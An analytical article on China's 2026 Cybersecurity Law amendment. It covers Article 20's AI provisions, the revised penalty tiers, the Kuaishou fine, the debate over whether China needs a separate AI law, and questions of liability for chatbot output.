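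Most of the first paragraph of Article 20 is about support for the industry. The state supports basic theoretical research in AI and the development of "key technologies such as algorithms". The CAC's rules require companies to file and control recommendation algorithms, but this paragraph treats algorithms as something for the state to fund.

Under Article 20, the state also advances infrastructure for training data and computing power. This gives ministries and local governments a statutory goal to cite when they build data centres or open up public data. The article sets no standard for the data, so a company that trains a model on inaccurate or narrow data does not breach it, although the company may breach the Generative AI Measures.

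Next, the state "improves AI ethical norms". The article doesn't define these norms, name the body that should write them or make them binding.

The duty to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision has the most regulatory weight. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so CSET translates the last item as "security supervision" and Geopolitechs as "safety supervision". Read broadly, the term could cover harm from a model's behaviour as well as attacks on the system that runs it. But the article does not specify which risks count, who must assess them or what happens when a system fails. It also does not require any body to write detailed rules, whereas Article 39 does so for data exports.

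The second paragraph of Article 20 concerns AI as a tool for defending networks, for example software that detects intrusions. Most of it comes from a paragraph in Article 18 of the 2016 law, which, in DigiChina's translation, supported new ways of managing cybersecurity and the use of "new network technologies" to improve protection. The amendment moved that paragraph to Article 20 and replaced "new network technologies" with AI and other new technologies.

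A company cannot violate Article 20, because every sentence in it has "the state" as its subject. It is in the chapter on support and promotion, separate from the chapters that set out operators' duties. The penalty clauses list the articles whose breach they punish, and Article 20 is not among them, so a regulator cannot fine anyone under it.

Lawyers have read the article in two ways. Zhang Yanlai, director of a law firm in Zhejiang, told Caixin that it gives future AI safety rules a legal foundation, and that adding AI clauses to existing statutes is more practical while a comprehensive AI law is not ready. Wang Xiang similarly described it as a "framework provision" on AI safety and development. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* reads it more modestly, saying that the amendment sets certain policy and regulatory goals for AI but does not change network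 operators' obligations.

Zhang is right that Article 20 helps the CAC. Before 2026, the CAC had to stretch provisions on networks, content and data to cover matters such as training data quality. It can now cite a statute that makes supervising AI a task of the state. This may not add much, because a general goal is weak support for a specific duty on a company.

Greenberg Traurig's reading is clearly better on penalties. The CAC and other departments still wrote their own fines into the 2026 measures on human-like interaction because Article 20 provides none.

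### Old and new fines

The amendment changed companies' liability mainly by revising the penalty clauses. The table compares fines in RMB for ordinary network operators and for the individuals directly responsible.

| Failure | Company, 2016 law | Company, since 2026 | Individual, 2016 law | Individual, since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security duties, Article 61 (2016 Article 59)** | | | | |
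| First finding | Warning only | Warning; optional fine of 10,000–50,000 | None | None |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to cybersecurity | 10,000–100,000 | 50,000–500,000 | 5,000–50,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | No higher tier | 500,000–2 million | No higher tier | 50,000–200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe consequences | No higher tier | 2–10 million | No higher tier | 200,000–1 million |
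| **Banned content, Article 69 (2016 Article 68 and part of 69)** | | | | |
| First finding | Warning; loss of unlawful gains | Warning and public criticism; optional fine of 50,000–500,000 | None | None |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 100,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million | 10,000–100,000 | 50,000–200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | No higher tier | 2–10 million | No higher tier | 200,000–1 million |

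Under the 2016 law, an operator that ignored an official order to remove content faced a minimum fine of RMB 50,000, lower than the minimum for leaving up content it had found itself. Article 69 now treats both failures the same way.

Lawyers disagree about who can face the top fine for poor security. The Library of Congress reads the RMB 10 million tier as applying only to operators of critical information infrastructure, with a limit of RMB 2 million for everyone else. Latham & Watkins reads it as applying to all network operators. The text supports Latham & Watkins's reading, since the tier covers acts under both preceding paragraphs, one of which concerns ordinary operators. But the tier's only example of an exceptionally severe consequence is critical infrastructure losing its main functions. An AI company that runs no such infrastructure might still face the top fine if, say, attackers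 used its compromised systems to disable a bank. The top tier for banned content, in Article 69, clearly applies to network operators in general.

Smaller changes affect technology companies and security researchers. The maximum fine for publishing information on vulnerabilities in breach of state rules rose from RMB 100,000 to RMB 1 million, and the higher tiers of Article 61 can apply if serious harm follows. Sellers of key network equipment that lacks the required certification previously faced no penalty under this law. They can now have their gains confiscated and be fined up to five times that amount. The maximum fine for obstructing inspections or refusing to help the police is still RMB 500,000.

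### Data breaches, leniency and foreign actors

Article 71 now refers personal information and data export violations to other statutes. The law previously set its own fines for both, capped at RMB 500,000 for unlawful exports. An AI company that collects users' chats without a lawful ground now faces a fine of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of revenue under the Personal Information Protection Law, while one that leaves terrorist propaganda online faces up to RMB 10 million for each violation. The CAC can therefore still seek the larger fine through a personal information violation, as it did with Didi, and it still has a strong incentive to look for one in any case it opens against a large platform.

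Article 73 requires the authorities to reduce or waive a penalty where the Administrative Penalty Law provides for it. According to Latham & Watkins, cooperation with an investigation and steps to limit the harm are possible grounds for a reduction, and a first violation with minor harm is a possible ground for a waiver. The Administrative Penalty Law already applied to these cases, so the article adds little new law, but it may help a company argue for leniency now that a first mistake can bring a fine.

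Article 77 (Article 75 in the 2016 law) extends the law's reach abroad. The old article covered only foreign attacks, intrusions and similar acts against critical information infrastructure that had serious consequences. The new one covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. Foreign actors can be legally liable even if the consequences aren't serious, but the police and other departments can freeze assets or impose other sanctions only if they are.

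A foreign company whose AI agent broke into Chinese networks could fall under Article 77. A foreign chatbot that criticised the Communist Party probably would not, because the law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and protecting their data from interference. The definition also mentions "illegal use" of networks, which leaves some room for a wider reading. In practice, the authorities can deal with foreign content more simply by having it blocked under Article 52.

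### An AI platform before and after the amendment

Suppose a Chinese company runs an app where users generate images and post them to a public feed. Its moderators find that some users are posting pornography, which the law prohibits, but leave it up because the feed is popular.

Under the 2016 law, the authorities would first have warned the company, ordered it to remove the posts and confiscated any unlawful gains. If it refused or the circumstances were serious, they would have fined the company between RMB 100,000 and 500,000 and the manager responsible up to RMB 100,000. The authorities could also have suspended the business or closed its website.

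Since January 2026, the authorities can fine the company RMB 500,000 on the first finding alone. If it refuses to act or the case is serious, the fine is RMB 500,000 to 2 million. If the posts have an exceptionally severe impact, the company pays RMB 2 million to 10 million and the manager pays RMB 200,000 to 1 million. In such cases the authorities must also impose a measure such as a suspension, closure of the app or loss of a licence. The September bill had made this optional, but the Constitution and Law Committee proposed deleting the word "may".

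The burden of the top fine depends on the company's size. For a start-up with annual revenue of RMB 20 million, it is half a year's revenue. For a platform with annual revenue of RMB 100 billion, it is one ten-thousandth, or less than an hour's revenue, a share no larger than Weibo paid in 2017. Under the 2022 draft, the same platform could have faced a fine of RMB 5 billion. The amendment therefore did least about the weak effect of fixed fines on very large companies, which the first cases had exposed.

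### The Kuaishou fine

The first big content case of 2026 did not fit the new scale of fines. On the night of 22 December 2025, obscene videos disrupted multiple livestreams on Kuaishou, a short-video app with 416 million daily users. The company temporarily shut its livestreaming portal, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026). On 6 February 2026, the Beijing cyberspace office fined Kuaishou RMB 119.1 million. The office acted under the CAC's guidance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued CNY 119.1 million fine against Kuaishou Technology* (2026).

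Cao (2026) reported for China Daily that the office found Kuaishou had not promptly fixed system vulnerabilities and other security risks, and had not immediately stopped or removed illegal content that users posted. The office cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Administrative Penalty Law, according to MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses* (2026).

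Neither version of the Cybersecurity Law obviously allows such a sum. The maximum fines for one security failure and one content failure total RMB 20 million under the amended law and RMB 600,000 under the 2016 law. The older limits should have applied, because Article 37 of the Administrative Penalty Law generally requires authorities to apply the rules in force when the violation occurred, unless later rules are more lenient. The failures may have continued into January, but even then the office would have needed at least 12 separate violations at the new maximum to reach RMB 119.1 million.

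The regulator may have counted each illegal stream or account as a separate violation. The reported findings don't include this calculation, and MLex's *China's record fine against Kuaishou raises questions over discretionary power* (2026) notes doubts about how the regulator used its discretion. If regulators can count violations this way, the RMB 10 million ceiling will limit fines on large platforms much less than its wording suggests.

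No published penalty from 2026 is known to clearly apply the new RMB 2–10 million tier. In September, the CAC publicised cases that included several fines under the Cybersecurity Law, but it did not disclose the amounts.

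## Is the Cybersecurity Law enough, or does China need an AI law?

As of early December 2026, China still has no general AI statute, and the government has not published a draft of one. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan (国务院, 2023) listed a draft AI law among the bills the council was preparing for the NPC Standing Committee, a lower priority than the 17 bills it intended to submit. The 2024 plan listed the draft again, and Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) expected the Standing Committee to receive it that year, but the committee did not. The 2025 plan (国务院, 2025) named no AI law.

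In 2026 the State Council returned to the subject in vaguer words, promising to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But no AI bill is among the 14 it intends to submit, or on its longer list of bills in preparation. The Standing Committee's own plan (全国人大常委会, 2026) lists 34 bills for review and puts AI legislation in a lower-priority group. Other bodies are to research and draft the legislation in that group, and the Committee will review it if circumstances allow. The State Council's wording could also mean several statutes instead of one.

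The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has been more definite. It promised on 31 July to speed up work on an "AI Law", the technology site IT之家 (2026) reported. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the commission's innovation and high-technology department, said on 3 November that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation as the main framework for a wider body of AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised better laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

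Three days later the Standing Committee ended a session without adopting an AI law, though it ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). The Cybersecurity Law took 17 months from first reading to adoption. At that pace, an AI bill first read in January 2027 would pass in mid-2028, so the CAC will probably have to rely on existing statutes for some time.

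### The case for building on existing law

Zou Xuegeng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, thinks existing law can cover much of AI regulation. In *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026), Zou argues that the deep synthesis and generative AI rules had already tested a balance between development and security, and that the 2025 amendment wrote the lessons from these separate rules into statute. Regulators and courts can then refine the details. For example, tools for defeating embedded AI labels improve along with the labels, and judges will need a series of cases to decide how autonomous or transparent a system is. Zou expects these cases to lead to further amendments.

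Fang Yu (方), the commentator who called the Cybersecurity Law the main upper-level law for content rules, also writes in *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革* (2026) that Article 20 sets the legal bounds of AI governance and represents China's basic approach to AI risk.

Both overstate what the amendment did. Article 20 includes none of the tools the CAC had tried out, such as algorithm filing, labels or responsibility for a model's output. It also contains no rule that a company could violate, so it hardly sets bounds.

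Zou's argument about method is better. The CAC finalized its April 2023 draft rules on generative AI in three months, whereas amending the Cybersecurity Law took three years from the first public draft. A detailed statute written in early 2023 might well have barely covered AI companions or agents.

Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that AI's uses differ so much across industries that a law covering all of them could contain only empty principles, while rules for each field can be precise. Zhi would pass a unified law once legislators understand how the technology develops, how industries use it and how the present rules work in practice. Local laws can provide some of that experience, and 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes them as scouting the way for national rules. However, AI may change too fast for legislators ever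 to meet Zhi's conditions.

Zhi also wants legislators to put innovation first and give companies room to test products and make mistakes. Delaying an AI law serves that aim if the alternative is a law that imposes many new licences and fines.

### The case for a separate law

Even Zhi thinks the present rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, recommends moving algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments into higher-level legislation "when appropriate", to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

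A rule's legal rank also affects how courts can use it. The lawyer Zeng Lin explains in 钟 (2026), *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, that judges can use the Generative AI Measures to decide how much care a provider should have taken, but not as the direct legal basis for finding copyright infringement. The Guangzhou Internet Court took this approach in February 2024, when it ordered an AI company to pay RMB 10,000 for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court found infringement under the Copyright Law and used the CAC's rules to show that the company had been careless, for instance because it had no channel for complaints.

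Another criticism, made by 钟, is that each department legislates for its own field, which leaves gaps. Joint rules help, such as the Generative AI Measures, which seven departments signed, but the CAC can't use a departmental rule to redistribute powers among ministries. Dai Xin, of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that AI legislation should concentrate on deciding which body makes which decisions and by what procedure.

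Two groups of scholars have outlined what a separate AI law might contain. In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law, available in English from DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It would create a National AI Office and require a licence to develop or provide AI on a "negative list" of risky products and services, while other AI would need only registration. Akin Gump noted that a second version, published in April 2024, kept this division to spare most companies excessive burdens.

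Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led work on the other draft, published in March 2024 and translated in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). The draft's main feature is a class of "critical AI" with extra safety duties. The class includes AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's rights, and foundation models (large models that others adapt for many purposes) above a certain scale. The Cybersecurity Law has no such class. Neither draft has official status.

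A newer proposal weakens the argument that industry is better off without an AI law. In October 2026, four law and legislation institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, published an expert draft. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. These complaints are plausible, because an app that recommends posts, generates pictures and offers an AI companion could fall under all six sets of CAC rules. A statute could merge the procedures in those rules, but it could also add a seventh set without merging them.

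### Responsibility for what a chatbot writes

Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law covers only what users publish, so a departmental rule, the Generative AI Measures, was needed to make providers responsible for a chatbot's own answers. 钟 reports that in August 2025 prosecutors in Shanghai's Xuhui district found that a company's model would, on request, draw soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes. Article 49 does not apply if a user asks for such a picture but does not publish it.

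The CAC has more legal support here than Article 49 alone provides. Article 50 (2016 Article 48) forbids any person or organisation to send electronic information that contains banned material, and a chatbot's answer is arguably information that its provider sends. Fines are harder to justify, because Article 69 sets them for operators that fail to carry out Article 49 or defy an official order. But the authorities could first use Article 52, which isn't limited to users' posts, to order the provider to stop the output, and then fine it if it refuses.

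China does not need an AI law to control banned output. Adding "or generated by the operator's services" to Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law would be enough. That amendment would not address harm that involves no banned content, such as a user's growing dependence on an AI companion, so the case for a new law is stronger there.

### Duties before release

Article 2 of the Generative AI Measures excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The CAC's April 2023 draft had no such clause, so the exclusion was probably a deliberate concession to research. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally for months without falling under the main rules on generative AI.

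The laboratory is still a network operator, so it must secure its systems under Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, and the data laws cover its training data. The police also enforce these laws against companies that have no public chatbot. In September 2025, according to 钟, they found that a supplier of training data had processed facial and other biometric information without the required impact assessment, penalised it and ordered it to correct the fault. Measures that the Ministry of Science and Technology and other departments issued in 2023 also require ethics reviews of some AI research, including work on systems that can sway public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk.

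None of this creates a general duty to test whether a new model could help someone write malware or make a biological weapon, or whether it might escape its developers' control. Article 23 protects the model from intruders but does not cover harm the model could do to others.

Both scholarly drafts would go further. The Academy's licence would cover development as well as sale, so a company working on a listed kind of AI would need approval before it had a product. Zhang's draft would impose duties on foundation models because of their scale, regardless of the content they produced. Licensing research could slow Chinese laboratories, and officials would have to draw up the list and keep it current. But these drafts address the largest gap in the present system, which the CAC could not safely close with a departmental rule based only on Article 20.

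A State Council regulation would be a middle option, since it could set heavier penalties than the CAC can without waiting for the legislature. The 2026 plan translated by China IP Law Update includes a revision of the 2000 regulation on internet information services, which the CAC is drafting with the industry and public security ministries. The revision could give duties for chatbots a stronger legal basis, but it is less suited to rules on models that the public cannot use.

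### Liability and the courts

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on how judges should decide disputes involving AI. According to Zou's summary, a company is generally liable for harm from AI only if it was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise, and judges should consider how the system was used, how autonomous it was and how transparent its technology was. Anyone who creates and uses or publishes a recognisable digital double of a person without consent infringes that person's rights. If a chatbot's output defames someone or invades their privacy and the victim notifies the provider, the provider must act promptly, for example by stopping the output, or pay for the damage.

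The opinions also cover driver-assistance systems. In CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained that after an accident, the driver, manufacturer and seller share the compensation according to their responsibility, or equally if a court cannot determine each party's share. Shen said the opinions exempt open-source developers from liability because they give their models away and cannot control later use. According to Shen, the most disputed issue during drafting was whether the rules would hold back technology and industry.

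The court settled these questions largely by applying the Civil Code, which supports Zou's view that much can be done without an AI statute. But the notice rule fits awkwardly with the CAC's approach. The CAC treats a chatbot company as the producer of its answers, while the court's rule resembles the one for platforms that host other people's posts. A company could therefore face an official penalty for an answer but owe the victim nothing, because no one had complained about it yet. Pan Jingui, a law professor quoted by Zhong, argues that the platform rule does not transfer easily, since developers shape a model's output through their choice of data, model design and filters.

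Judges also have limited power to change liability rules. Articles 1165 and 1166 of the Civil Code allow presumed fault or liability without fault only where a law provides for it. Someone harmed by a chatbot therefore generally has to prove that its developer was careless, even though the company holds most of the evidence. The legislature reversed that burden for misuse of personal information in 2021 and could do the same for high-risk AI, but the court could not do so on its own. The opinions are also not a formal judicial interpretation, so judges can use them in their reasoning but must base their decisions on the Civil Code or another law.

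Copyright in training data may need yet another statute. Zeng told 钟 that the Copyright Law has no specific provision on training models, and that settling the question will require amending that law and further guidance from the courts. Legislators are already taking this approach to autonomous vehicles, which have a separate chapter in a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that the Standing Committee reviewed in August (Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). An AI law would not have to settle every question of liability, and one that tried might well become the vague text that Zhi fears.

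### Who would lead under an AI law

Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicted in 2023 that the CAC's early rules would prepare the way for a national AI law. He argued that each new regulation would be easier to write because officials could reuse tools such as the algorithm registry and would gain experience. He also thought that the CAC's leading role might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, its main area of expertise, and that the Ministry of Science and Technology might gain influence.

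The CAC reused its existing procedures in its rules on chatbots and AI companions. If it can adapt them to each new product, the legislature is under less pressure to act, which may be part of why China has not passed an AI law.

Sheehan's prediction about the CAC has come only partly true. The CAC still writes most rules for AI services, and the companion rules extended its role well beyond removing banned posts. But the Ministry of Public Security drafted the road safety bill, the Supreme People's Court has taken on civil liability, and the planning agency, more than the science ministry, has become the public voice for an AI law. The Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office is the CAC, also called for basic AI legislation on 23 October, in its informatisation plan for 2026–2030, 新京报 (2026) reported. Whichever body leads the drafting will strongly influence whether the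 law concentrates on industrial policy, content or model safety.
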